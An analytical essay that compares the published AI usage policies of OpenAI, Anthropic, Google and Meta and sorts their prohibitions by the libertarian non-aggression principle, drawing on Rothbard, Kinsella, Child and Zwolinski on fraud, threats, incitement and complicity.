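# AI usage policies sorted by the non-aggression principle

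## The four policies and the non-aggression principle

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is the set of published, contractually binding rules on what people may do with a company's AI. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) runs to fewer than 500 words and bans both malware and "the insulting of others". Spreading malware involves breaking into other people's computers and damaging them or robbing their owners, while getting a chatbot to write a rude poem about a colleague at worst hurts the colleague's feelings. Google lists the two bans a few lines apart and ranks neither above the other.

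The non-aggression principle is the libertarian rule that no one may start the use or threat of force against another person or their property, and most of its defenders take it to cover fraud as well. The prohibitions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta publish can be sorted into those that a rule against force, threats and fraud would keep, those it would drop and those it leaves ambiguous. Such a rule would keep a ban on malware, for example, but drop a ban on insults. None of the four companies mentions the principle in its policy, so any such sorting is an outsider's interpretation of their wording. The sorting is also not an argument that a company should run its service on libertarian lines.

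### The texts

The other three policies, besides Google's, are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policies differ greatly in length.

| Company | Date of the text | Who must follow it | Headings | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective 20 November 2026 | Users of OpenAI's services | 4 | 31 |
| Anthropic | Effective 12 November 2026 | Anyone who submits inputs, directly or through another company's product | 15 | 88 |
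| Google | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Users of generative AI in the Google products that refer to the policy | 4 | 20 |
| Meta | 2025 | Anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 | 5 | 27 |

A clause here is a single prohibition at the lowest level of a policy's list. The count of 31 clauses for OpenAI excludes its rules on training other models, and the count of 88 for Anthropic excludes its conditions for high-risk uses.

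The numbers in the last column mostly reflect how finely each company divided its prohibitions into bullets, not how strict its policy is. OpenAI covers hacking, property damage and intellectual property in a single bullet. Anthropic has eight bullets on breaking into computer systems, and separate ones for critical infrastructure and for intellectual property. OpenAI also puts some prohibitions in the sentences above its bullets, such as a general ban on attempts to compromise other people's privacy, and a count of bullets misses those.

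Google's policy is the oldest of the four, and it is still current. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found the December 2024 text in place on 21 October 2026 and has recorded no change since it began watching. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said that the 2024 text simplified the language and introduced no new policies. Its four headings cover dangerous or illegal activities; the security of services; sexual, violent or hateful content; and deception. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. According to the help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, notifies people who break the rules, may restrict the accounts of those who keep breaking them,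 and allows appeals.

Anthropic's policy is by far the longest. ConductAtlas gives its effective date as 12 November 2026. It applies to people who chat with Claude, Anthropic's model, to developers who build on it, to customers who reach it through a cloud provider, and to the end users of those developers' products. The 88 clauses all belong to Anthropic's Universal Usage Standards, which apply to every user and purpose. They cover subjects from nuclear weapons to plagiarism and include a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which has no counterpart in the other three lists.

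Anthropic's policy follows its universal standards with requirements for activities it allows under certain conditions, which are therefore left out of the count. In eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and hiring, a user may have Claude make recommendations about a particular person only if a qualified human reviews them and that person learns that AI was involved. Similar conditions apply to six kinds of physical action, such as steering a vehicle or running machinery that could crush somebody. A short final part gives guidelines for chatbots, products for minors and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through tools and browsers). Anthropic may also write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its penalties for suspected violations range from a warning to termination.

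OpenAI has applied one set of policies across its products since October 2025. The current version groups its prohibitions under four headings: protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping young people safe, and "empower people", which covers fraud, cheating in school, political campaigning and automated high-stakes decisions. A fifth part restricts the use of OpenAI's models to train competitors. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, but it also lists approval requirements for national security work and for platforms that resell access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions to some of the rules. Any of these lists could change. OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that people could not build tweet generators.

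### Meta's several documents

Meta has no single policy for all its AI. The Meta AI assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp has its own terms of service, and developers who use Meta's hosted models come under separate terms. Developers' programs send requests to these models through an API. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that in July 2026 Meta renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API and widened it from the Llama family to "Meta Models" in general. The new terms incorporate a separate Model API Acceptable Use Policy. ConductAtlas also records that Meta revised the terms again on 5 August 2026, so that the use policy now covers the actions an AI takes on a user's behalf as well as the text it produces.

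Meta distributes Llama as weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who accepts the licence can run them on their own machines. Each generation of Llama has its own usage policy. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* is nearly the same as Llama 4's, but it lacks two of the Llama 4 bans, one on removing usage restrictions or safety measures and one on using the model with third-party tools designed for unlawful content or conduct. Its clause on military uses also leaves out the American statutes on biological and chemical weapons, which the Llama 4 clause names.

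Muse Glimmer differs from the others. Meta released the model, which is small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer, on 10 August 2026, as Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, announced in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence, sets conditions about notices and patents but doesn't restrict what people may use the model for. In the "out-of-scope" entry of the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta rules out only uses that break the law or the licence.

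Meta's card for Muse Glimmer mentions "Our Usage Policy" in a passage of advice to developers, and in the copy of the card on DeepInfra's *Muse Glimmer 30B* the link leads to a file named USAGE_POLICY.md in the model's repository. But nothing seems to bind users to the policy. Neither the card nor the Apache licence makes accepting it a condition of using the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, by contrast, requires that use of the model adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy. For somebody who downloads Muse Glimmer and runs it at home, the usage policy is probably best understood as advice.

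The Llama 4 text is therefore the best one to sort. It is a complete list of prohibitions, the licence makes it binding, and Meta still offers Llama 4 on its developer site alongside the newer Muse models. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, reproduces the same document under the title *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*.

Using the Llama 4 policy limits the comparison. Its rules don't govern Muse Spark, the larger model from which Meta derived Muse Glimmer. Meta also mostly cannot see how people use Llama 4. It asks the public to report violations to an email address, while OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off an account. The other companies' usage policies also include some rules, such as the ban on training competing models, that Meta puts in its API terms instead, so a count of the Llama 4 clauses will include fewer rules that protect the company's own service.

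### Rules for users and rules for models

A usage policy tells people what they may do with a model, and it often differs from the rules a company uses to shape what the model will say. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), notes that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate impolite text. A user who asks such a model to swear has not broken the contract, even if the model declines.

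Anthropic's products may block an output in real time, but the company tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Similarly, someone who gets a model to write ransomware has breached the policy even if nothing was blocked.

The two sets of rules influence each other. A longer paper, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), reports that many developers train their models with human feedback partly to make outputs that would violate the policy less likely. For Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, the risks that Meta wanted this training to reduce closely matched the prohibitions in the licence. The usage policy is therefore a rough guide to what a model will refuse. This section covers only the contractual rules. A clause can be compatible with the non-aggression principle while the model behind it refuses too much, or the other way round.

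### The principle

Murray Rothbard, an American economist and the principle's best-known advocate, gave it its standard form in *For a New Liberty* (1973): no person or group may aggress against the person or property of anybody else. He treated this as the axiom from which the rest of libertarian politics follows. He defined aggression as "the initiation of the use or threat of physical violence", so someone who fights off a mugger uses force but commits no aggression, because the mugger started it.

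Rothbard applied the non-aggression principle to governments as well as individuals. He argued that if it is wrong for a neighbour to take your money by threat, it is also wrong for a tax office. This is an extreme position, and many self-described libertarians hold much more moderate views. It matters for usage policies because several of them ban "illegal" conduct in general. On Rothbard's view, a statute cannot turn a peaceful act into aggression, so whether an act is illegal does not determine whether it violates the principle.

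The axiom rests on self-ownership, the claim that each person owns their own body simply by being human. Rothbard defended this claim by eliminating the alternatives. If people do not own themselves, he argued, then either some people own others or everybody owns an equal share of everybody else. He rejected the first option because it gives one class of humans rights that it denies to another, and so cannot be a rule for all humans. He thought the second was absurd in practice because nobody could do anything without everyone else's permission, and a small group would end up granting it. His argument assumes that a human body must have an owner, as a field does. A reader who thinks nobody can own a person, including themselves, can reject all three options.

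Rothbard then extended ownership from bodies to things. He followed John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, in holding that a person who works on unowned land or materials comes to own them. After that, ownership passes by gift or exchange. A sculptor who shapes unowned clay owns the statue, and whoever buys it owns it next. Theft and vandalism are aggression because they violate ownership acquired in these ways. Hard cases therefore depend largely on the theory of property. For example, whether copying a song is aggression depends on whether a person can own a song, and libertarians disagree about that.

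In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard counts a threat as aggression if it is direct and immediate, but a vague sense that somebody may turn dangerous does not justify force against them. He also counts fraud as aggression, calling it "implicit theft". If a seller takes payment for a laptop and ships a brick, the seller holds the buyer's money without consent, because the buyer agreed to part with it only in exchange for a laptop. By this reasoning, a lie that takes nothing from anyone is not fraud. The philosopher James Child argued in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* (1994) that libertarians cannot derive a ban on fraud from their own premises. Most libertarians still treat fraud as aggression, so a sorting that left it out would apply a rule that few of them hold.

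Rothbard also distinguished what people have a right to do from what they ought to do. His non-aggression principle addresses only when force is justified. A company owns its servers and may set the terms on which strangers use them, much as a host may ask guests not to swear at the table. Google's rule against insults therefore violates nobody's rights, but the principle gives no reason to have the rule, so a company that wants it must justify it on other grounds.

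John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that the only good reason to exercise power over people against their will is to prevent harm to others. Like Rothbard, Mill refused to protect competent adults from themselves, but harm is a much broader idea than aggression. Mill thought society could compel a witness to testify or hold a man to account for failing to save a life, and Rothbard allowed neither. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg later defined harm, for this purpose, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. A landlord who refuses to rent to a woman because of her race harms her in this sense, even if nobody touches her or her property.

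Feinberg also thought that preventing serious offence to other people, and not only preventing harm, can be a good reason for a criminal law. He defended this offense principle in *Offense to Others* (1985), where he asked readers to imagine a bus ride they cannot easily leave, on which fellow passengers do one revolting or mortifying thing after another but harm no one. Under the principle, lawmakers have to weigh how intense and lasting the offence is, and how easily people could have avoided it, against the value of the conduct and of free expression. Offence that people willingly risked does not count. Of Feinberg's principles, this one gives the best support for a ban on "the insulting of others", but the support is uneven. It is strongest for abuse sent to a person who cannot escape it. It does not extend to a rude poem that only the person who asked for it will ever read, because nobody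 is exposed to the poem unwillingly.

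## How a clause is sorted

The sorting puts four questions, in this order, to the conduct a clause names:

1. Does the conduct use force, or a credible threat of force, against a person or their property?
2. Does it take property by deceit?
3. Does it directly help someone else do either of these?
4. Did the affected person consent?

Conduct is aggression if the answer to any of the first three questions is yes and the affected person did not consent. Force here includes quiet interference with property, such as a burglar picking a lock or somebody breaking into a server. Consent comes last because it can cancel an earlier yes. A boxer who punches his opponent in the ring commits no aggression, and neither does a security firm that breaks into a client's network at the client's request. The questions of how direct the help must be, and when incitement or risk alone is enough, matter most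 for the clauses on violence and weapons.

Rothbard died in 1995 and never wrote about chatbots, so the questions are one interpretation of his principle. They leave out whether the conduct is illegal and how upsetting it is, since neither makes an act aggression in his view.

The verdict on a clause depends on the conduct it mainly names, not the worst use anyone could imagine for that conduct, because almost any request could help an aggressor. For example, a limerick can carry a death threat, and a swindler can use a good translation.

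Google's ban on helping with frauds, scams and other deceptive actions is sorted as "keep". A scam takes property by deceit, which answers the second question. "Other deceptive actions" might also cover a harmless prank, but the clause is plainly about fraud.

Google also bans sexually explicit content, such as pornography. This clause is a drop because nobody threatens anyone or takes anything when an adult asks for an erotic story about invented characters. Separate clauses cover child abuse and nonconsensual intimate images, so this one doesn't need to.

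One Google clause covers harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse and insults. Intimidation can be a threat of force, while an insult only offends. Neither is clearly the clause's main concern, so the clause counts as ambiguous, and specifically as mixed. If Google split it in two, the resulting clauses could get different verdicts.

Anthropic's clause on intellectual property is ambiguous for another reason. It covers one kind of conduct, but libertarians disagree about whether anyone can own a song or an invention. Reading the clause more carefully will not settle that disagreement, so the verdict is disputed.

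Google's ban on bypassing its safety filters belongs with the company's own terms. Such clauses protect the company's service and are counted separately.

The own-terms group also needs a limit, or it would include every clause. Google could declare that it lends out its servers only for the uses its policy allows. Every breach, even the rude poem, would then be an unauthorised use of Google's property, and so a kind of trespass. All twenty of Google's clauses would become keeps, and the sorting would not distinguish between them. The four questions therefore apply to the conduct as if the company had no rule against it.

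### Why fraud counts

The second question assumes that deceit can be a form of theft. Rothbard bases this on his theory of contract, in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that also appears online as Mises Daily's *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*. He held that the law should enforce transfers of property but not promises. Suppose a film actor agrees to appear at a theatre and then stays at home. In Rothbard's view, the actor owes the owners nothing, even if they spent money on publicity, because he holds nothing of theirs. If they paid him in advance, he must return the money, which is still theirs because they transferred it on condition that he appear.

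Rothbard treated fraud the same way. If a seller ships a brick instead of a laptop, the seller hasn't met the agreed condition, so title to the buyer's money never passes. The seller's wrong is keeping the money, and the lie only explains why the buyer handed it over.

Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian lawyer, distinguished fraud from mere lying in Mises Wire's *The Problem with "Fraud"*. If he falsely claimed on a website to have written *The Da Vinci Code*, he would be lying but not defrauding anyone. In his example of fraud, Ethan sells Karen a bucket of apples for $20, knowing they are rotten. Karen agreed to pay only on the condition that Ethan wasn't knowingly cheating her, so he has her money without her consent.

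Kinsella's version requires Ethan to know about the rot. Rothbard's apparently doesn't, since he wrote that selling goods that fall short of the seller's description amounts to theft. By that standard, an honest mistake about the weight of a packet would also be theft. The difference rarely matters for usage policies, because people who run scams know they are deceiving others.

*Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* (Child 1994) is the best-known attack on this view. Child grants libertarians two basic rights, over their own persons and their property, and says that only force, threats of force and theft by stealth violate them. He then tests fraud against that list using the nursery tale of Jack, here a competent adult, who swaps his cow for three "magic" beans.

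A robber who holds Jack down and a thief who leads the cow away at night both bypass Jack's judgement. The con men make Jack an offer, which he considers and accepts. They try to influence his judgement, but so does any honest seller who points out a product's merits. A threat of force also works through the victim's judgement, but unlike a lie about beans, it violates his right to be safe from attack. Libertarians hold adults responsible for their own bargains. Child concluded that Jack should have been more sceptical and has no enforceable claim to the cow.

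Child also thought libertarians could not just add a ban on fraud as an extra axiom. Child argued that someone who adds it because markets work better without fraud has no principled way to refuse other restrictions that would also help markets, and enough of these would erode self-ownership. The writer Will Wilkinson, quoted in Econlib (2009), had a similar worry about the phrase "force or fraud". The "or" seemed to him to imply that fraud is not force, and he asked why libertarians should not add more "or"s.

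The usual reply is Rothbard's theory of title. Smith applied it in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle* to a jeweller who takes $1,000 for a diamond ring and hands over a fake. Until the jeweller supplies a real diamond or a refund, he holds the buyer's property, as a burglar holds a stolen computer. On this account, a buyer who sends the police to recover the money isn't initiating force.

Child had anticipated a related reply, in which buyers insist on warranties and the state enforces them as contracts. He conceded that this might be fatal to his thesis, but he doubted that a libertarian state could enforce contracts at all. He reasoned that if buyers must see through lies about beans, they presumably must also see through insincere promises. He also argued that two libertarian theories of contract, by Eric Mack and Randy Barnett, assume a right not to be deceived, so they cannot be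 used to prove that the right exists.

These answers work better against theories that treat promises as binding than against Rothbard, who agreed that a bare promise binds nobody. If Jack may give his cow away, he may surely give it away on a condition. If he says "only if the beans are magic", and they are not, it is hard to see how the cow changed owners. The reply is weaker when nobody states a condition. Kinsella's account needs a no-fraud condition in ordinary sales, and Child could fairly ask where it comes from. Most buyers would probably insist on it if asked. That may be enough, but the condition would then rest on what buyers want, not on the non-aggression axiom.

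Child himself wrote that he had found no libertarian willing to tolerate fraud, so the sorting still counts fraud as aggression. Libertarians disagree somewhat about the remedy. A Cato Institute post argues that government should only enforce contracts and not make fraud a crime, while the US Libertarian Party's platform endorses government prohibitions of fraud. Either way, fraud is a wrong that the victim is entitled to have undone by force, so the verdict on a clause does not change.

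A reader who accepts Child's argument would move the clauses on fraud from keep to drop. Some scams would still count as aggression. A criminal who tricks a woman into revealing her bank password and then empties her account commits theft by stealth, which Child counted as a violation of rights. But if the criminal tricks her into sending the money herself, she has no claim under Child's argument.

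### What a company may refuse

Whether a user commits aggression by doing something is a separate question from whether a company commits aggression by refusing to help. The non-aggression principle therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a company has no right to turn down a request just because the request is peaceful.

Rothbard argued in *"Human Rights" as Property Rights* that rights such as free speech make sense only as property rights. In *Power and Market*, he complained that people who claim a right to say whatever they like forget to ask where they have it. They have it on their own property, or on the property of someone who lets them speak, but not in a stranger's living room. He also treated falsely shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre as a question of property. In *For a New Liberty*, he pointed out that the person shouting must be either the theatre's owner (or the owner's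 agent) or a paying patron, so the case depends on what the owner and patrons agreed to when the tickets were sold.

In *Contra Matt Zwolinski on Murray Rothbard on Ownership and Property* (2025), the economist Walter Block lists free association as one of the three foundations of Rothbard's theory. Under this principle, nobody should have to associate with anyone else against their will. Rothbard applied it to workers who quit after promising to stay. In his view, employers may not force them back to work, but they may all agree never to hire them again.

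An AI company that declines a lawful request on its own servers therefore aggresses against no one. The user can still write the text himself or take the request elsewhere. So no clause in a usage policy can violate the principle, though the principle may not provide a reason for the clause. A company may still keep a clause that the sorting drops because customers like it, or because its staff don't want to run a pornography service.

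Rothbard's own theory limits this freedom when the customer has paid. A company that charges for a year's subscription and closes the account after a week may be holding money that the customer paid for a year of service. Whether it must refund the rest depends on the terms the customer accepted.

Meta's Llama 4 is also different, because people run the model on their own machines and Meta has no service to withhold. Meta restricts users through the licence instead. Rothbard allowed an owner to sell most of the rights in a thing and reserve the others. His example was a developer who sells a house but keeps the right to build above a certain height. Whether a reserved right still applies when a file is copied to another computer depends on the dispute over intellectual property.

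Some libertarians find this view of refusal too complacent. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, asks readers to imagine that a single owner buys whole cities through legitimate deals and then dictates what the residents may wear, read and say. Life there would look like life under a dictatorship, yet Rothbard would have to call the residents free, since nobody has invaded their property. American company towns of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries partly resembled this, since employers owned the housing, shops and schools, and sometimes even the currency.

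Zwolinski says this is a point about the concept of freedom, not a prediction. It also applies to AI. If every company refused the same lawful request, users would have nowhere to take it, but the refusals still wouldn't violate the non-aggression principle. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong there needs an idea of freedom that includes more than property.

### Objections to the principle itself

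Zwolinski had already attacked the principle more broadly in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013). He argued that it would prohibit the smoke from a neighbour's fireplace, and that it forbids tiny harms that bring enormous benefits, such as a very small tax on billionaires to vaccinate tens of thousands of poor children. He also argued that it must treat either all risks as aggression or none, cannot prohibit fraud, depends entirely on a theory of property, and would let a parent starve a three-year-old.

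David Gordon, a Rothbardian philosopher, answered several of these objections in Mises Wire's *Zwolinski on the NAP*. He argued that societies settle by convention how much smoke or risk counts as an invasion, and that the principle does not rule this out. He also argued that starving a child who cannot leave is murder. Smith responded to Zwolinski's example of a man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at somebody's head. He said that this is a threat, whatever the odds, and that road accidents belong in a different category.

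Gordon's appeal to convention is sensible, but if custom decides where aggression begins, the answer does not follow from an axiom by logic alone, and it might differ in another society.

Zwolinski later wrote in *The NAP is Back!* (2016) that he would not reject the principle after all, though he still doubted that a libertarian theory could rest on it. In the abstract of *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016), he calls the absolute ban on aggression "grossly implausible" and proposes a more moderate one.

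Most of this doesn't affect how clauses are sorted. Sorting a clause requires knowing whether the conduct is aggression, not whether a small aggression might be right in an emergency. The objection about property is more serious. In Zwolinski's example, a man hiding in the bushes leaps out and clubs a stranger who is crossing a field. If the man owns the field and the stranger had no permission to cross it, then on the libertarian view the stranger is the aggressor, even though the man with the club looks like one.

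Smith replied that Rothbard deliberately built property rights into his definition of aggression, so pointing out that the definition depends on them is no criticism. That defends Rothbard against the charge of muddle but concedes Zwolinski's main point. Gordon also agreed that the principle does not tell us what property rights people have. Where libertarians disagree about who owns what, the four questions cannot settle how to sort a clause, so the sorting needs a "disputed" verdict. Inventions are the clearest case, and personal data may be another.

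### How other researchers have coded usage policies

Earlier studies sorted usage policies by subject. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States, and recorded which uses each one explicitly prohibited. The policies varied widely in detail. Stability AI listed more than 45 prohibited uses, while the Technology Innovation Institute's policy for Falcon 180B banned little more than harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people. Eight of the 30 policies restricted legal, medical or financial advice. Unlike Google and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly banned political campaigning. Meta was among the few to mention eating disorders.

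This kind of comparison is useful for showing where companies differ, and it records what they prohibited in early 2024. But Klyman counted explicit references, and he warned that the count could miss similar bans worded slightly differently. Several policies also changed significantly while he was writing. Written bans are also limited evidence of what companies do in practice. Klyman cites an earlier Stanford study of ten leading developers, only three of which disclosed how they enforced their policies.

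A larger project, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), started from 16 policies by nine companies that develop AI and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers read every document line by line, listed each risk mentioned and merged those that differed only in wording. They did this by hand because language models might make things up. They ended up with 314 categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

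The researchers then measured how many of the 45 middle-level categories each company covered, counting a passing mention as half a point. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each scored above 70%. They caution that coverage doesn't measure how hard a company works on safety, and that more of it is not always better. Some of the categories come from Chinese rules against "subverting state power" and "damaging state interests", which the researchers describe as censorship. Coverage also depends on drafting. When OpenAI replaced its detailed 2023 policy with a simpler one in 2024, its treatment of computer security shrank to a brief mention.

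Because both studies group prohibitions by topic, neither can show how many prohibit aggression. The AIR 2024 category "Operational Misuses", for instance, includes advice in heavily regulated industries, automated decision-making and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. A man who asks a chatbot for tax advice and gets a poor answer has suffered no aggression, because he asked for the advice and nobody took anything from him. But someone who knowingly sends an unsafe machine into a crowd commits aggression against the people it hits, because they never agreed to the risk.

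## Violence, threats and weapons

All four companies ban using their AI for violence and terrorism. OpenAI prohibits "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". Google bans content that facilitates "violent extremism or terrorism" and, in a separate clause, "violence or the incitement of violence". Meta puts "violence or terrorism" first among its examples of unlawful activity. Anthropic forbids users to facilitate or promote "any act of violence or intimidation targeting individuals, groups, animals, or property".

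The non-aggression principle supports keeping these bans, because someone who plans a stabbing or a bombing is initiating force against people who never agreed to it. The wording is a little broader than the principle. "Any act of violence", read literally, covers self-defence, such as a woman breaking the grip of a man who has grabbed her. Anthropic's clause also protects animals from their owners, whereas the principle protects only people and their property. But the clause is mainly about attacks on other people.

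The word "terrorism" is harder to classify because governments often apply it to rebels. In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) argued that some revolutions could be legitimate, because rebels can raise money voluntarily and attack only the rulers. His example was the Irish Republican Army in its later years, which by his account attacked only British troops and government property. On this view, rebels aren't necessarily the aggressors just because a government calls them terrorists. But terrorism usually means attacks on civilians, and Rothbard thought no cause could justify killing innocent people.

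### Threats

A threat can be aggression even if nobody is hurt. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard describes a man who pulls a gun in the street, demands a wallet, and leaves with it without touching the victim. Rothbard treats this as equivalent to an attack because the gunman got the wallet by making his victim expect to be shot. In *Causation and Aggression*, Kinsella and Tinsley (2004) also count a threat to stab someone as aggression.

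A threat counts as aggression only if it is a threat of force. Suppose customers warn a shopkeeper that they will picket his shop and call for a boycott unless he lowers his prices. He may lose a lot of money, but Rothbard held that people have a right to organise a boycott, so they may presumably warn him that one is coming.

Rothbard took a similar view of blackmail. He would have made it legal because a man who demands money to keep an affair secret is threatening to talk, which is not force. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, disagreed in the chapter *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk* of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that the victim would be just as well off if the blackmailer didn't exist, and that someone who sells silence may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet, such as the extra royalties an author would earn by putting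 the secret in a book.

Rothbard insisted that a threat be direct and immediate because vague dangers can excuse almost any restriction. Supporters of alcohol prohibition in the 1920s argued that drinking leads to crime. Rothbard replied that the state could just as well force everyone to take vitamins, on the theory that people who lack them become irritable and break the law.

This test applies less clearly to written threats. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter telling a witness that his house will burn down if he testifies next month. The letter is best treated as aggression, though a strict reader might say that a fire a month away is not immediate. The witness has to decide now whether to give in, and the gunman's threat counted as aggression because it extracted obedience. Sending the letter is also an overt act, which Rothbard required. A user who only writes in his diary that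 he would like to burn the house down has threatened nobody.

None of the four policies has a clause that covers only threats of force. OpenAI's clause covers "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", Meta's lists "threatening" with harassment, abuse and bullying, and Google's puts intimidation alongside insults. All three clauses are mixed. Anthropic's ban on "violence or intimidation" still counts as a keep, since "intimidation" next to "violence" most naturally means a threat of violence.

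### Helping with an attack

Most of these clauses also cover people who help others to commit violence. Kinsella and Tinsley illustrate complicity with a bank robbery in which one person drives the getaway car, another controls the crowd, a third gives directions by walkie-talkie and a fourth takes the money. They hold all four responsible, because each wanted the robbery to happen and used the others to bring it about. They don't divide the blame into shares, so if two robbers spend a victim's $10,000 and only one has any money when they are caught, that one owes the victim the full amount.

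Under the non-aggression principle, someone who helps with a crime is an aggressor only if they intend the crime. Kinsella and Tinsley describe a courier who delivers a letter bomb without knowing what is inside. Only the bomber is an aggressor, because he used the courier as a tool. Similarly, a student who has a chatbot translate a stranger's message without knowing that it is part of an attack plan has done nothing wrong under the principle. A ban on facilitating violence might still catch the student, because a company often can't tell what a user knows. But the ban mainly targets users who know what they are helping with, so it is a keep.

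Companies also step in earlier than Rothbard would allow a victim to use force. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company acts, and may revoke access, when it detects someone trying to use its tools "to potentially plan or carry out violence". Rothbard would have found "potentially" much too weak to justify an arrest, but his test does not restrict closing an account, because that uses no force.

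Attacks on critical infrastructure are also aggression. A saboteur who shuts down a waterworks interferes with equipment he doesn't own and endangers everyone who drinks the water. Anthropic bans users from facilitating the destruction or disruption of power grids, water treatment plants and emergency services, and from breaking into election, healthcare and financial systems. OpenAI has no separate clause on such attacks, but its ban on destroying or breaching "another's system or property" covers them. Google bans harm to its own or others' "infrastructure or services". These are all keeps, including OpenAI's clause, which also mentions intellectual property but is mainly about destruction and intrusion.

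Anthropic also bans interference with military bases, a clause libertarians would disagree about among themselves. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argued that governments are unjust and criminal owners of the property they hold. But someone who accepts a minimal state, as Nozick did, thinks defence is part of its proper job and would see sabotage of a base as an attack.

Meta also bans using Llama 4 for the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". This would stop an engineer from using it to run a waterworks she is in charge of, even though she commits no aggression by running it with the owner's permission. The clause is a drop because it covers safe machines as well as any so dangerous that running them near strangers would count as aggression.

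### Incitement

Suppose a user asks for a speech urging an angry crowd to smash up a particular bakery. He plans to read it aloud that evening and then go home.

Rothbard discusses nearly the same case in *The Ethics of Liberty*. A man called Green shouts at a crowd to burn, loot and kill, and the crowd does so without further help from him. Rothbard thought Green was not responsible, because each rioter was free to ignore him. The head of a criminal gang is different, since he planned the crimes with the people who carry them out. By this reasoning, the bakery speech is aggression only if the speaker arranged the attack with some of the crowd beforehand.

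Kinsella and Tinsley deny that another person's free choice breaks the chain of causation in this way. If it did, a man who posts a letter bomb would be innocent, because his victim chose to open it. They also imagine a man who uses a remote control to direct a tank into his neighbour's house, killing the neighbour. It then turns out that a driver inside the tank was following the man's commands on a screen. They hold the man equally guilty with or without the driver.

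Kinsella and Tinsley treat persuasion the same way. If one man talks another into planting a car bomb, the persuader has used the other man as his means of killing. They would consider the man who gave the bakery speech an aggressor, along with the rioters, if he intended the attack and his speech helped to cause it.

Walter Block sides with Rothbard, but he makes exceptions for people who use threats or payment to get others to commit crimes. Kinsella and Tinsley find the exceptions arbitrary, since payment is only one way to persuade somebody and gratitude may work just as well. Another objection, from a post on Econlib, is that Rothbard regarded the state as a criminal gang, yet most political leaders never personally hurt anyone, so he can condemn them only if giving orders is itself a crime.

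One possible reply, based on Rothbard's example of a gang leader, is that a president and his bomber pilots are carrying out a shared plan, while Green and the rioters are not. Mortellaro (2009), in *Causation and Responsibility*, defended Rothbard's position and tried to remove inconsistencies from Block's. Block (2011), in *Rejoinder to Kinsella and Tinsley on Incitement, Causation, Aggression and Praxeology*, praised much of Kinsella and Tinsley's paper but rejected parts of it.

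Kinsella and Tinsley seem right about free choice, since a gang member can also refuse an order. But their test is hard to limit. They ask whether someone who votes for socialism or speaks in favour of it is a cause of the aggression that officials later commit, and they don't answer. If so, a lot of ordinary political argument would count as aggression. They concede that hard cases will depend on the judge's or jury's sense of justice. Rothbard's rule is easier to apply, but under it the man outside the bakery would go free.

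American constitutional law falls between these positions. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of violence only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Reading the speech to an angry crowd near the bakery could meet both conditions, but a pamphlet saying that people should attack such shops one day almost certainly would not. Like Kinsella and Tinsley, the court looked at the speaker's purpose and at whether the words could bring about the violence. It also required the danger to be imminent, which they do not. The test limits only what governments may punish.

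Meta's clause on "any content intended to incite or promote violence" is disputed because it mainly covers incitement. Google's clause is still a keep because it lists violence itself before incitement. Anthropic's ban on inciting or promoting "violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior" is mixed because hateful behaviour need not involve force.

### Praise and material support

Praising an attack that has already happened does not help anyone commit it. Kinsella and Tinsley borrow an example from the German philosopher Adolf Reinach, in which a man sends someone into a forest, hoping lightning will kill him, and it does. The man did not commit murder, because he only hoped for the death, but he would be a murderer if he had somehow calculated where and when the lightning would strike. Kinsella and Tinsley apply this to the Israeli government's assassination of Sheikh Ahmed Yassin,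 the founder of Hamas. They hold the assassins and the government responsible, but not the members of the public who wanted him dead or celebrated afterwards.

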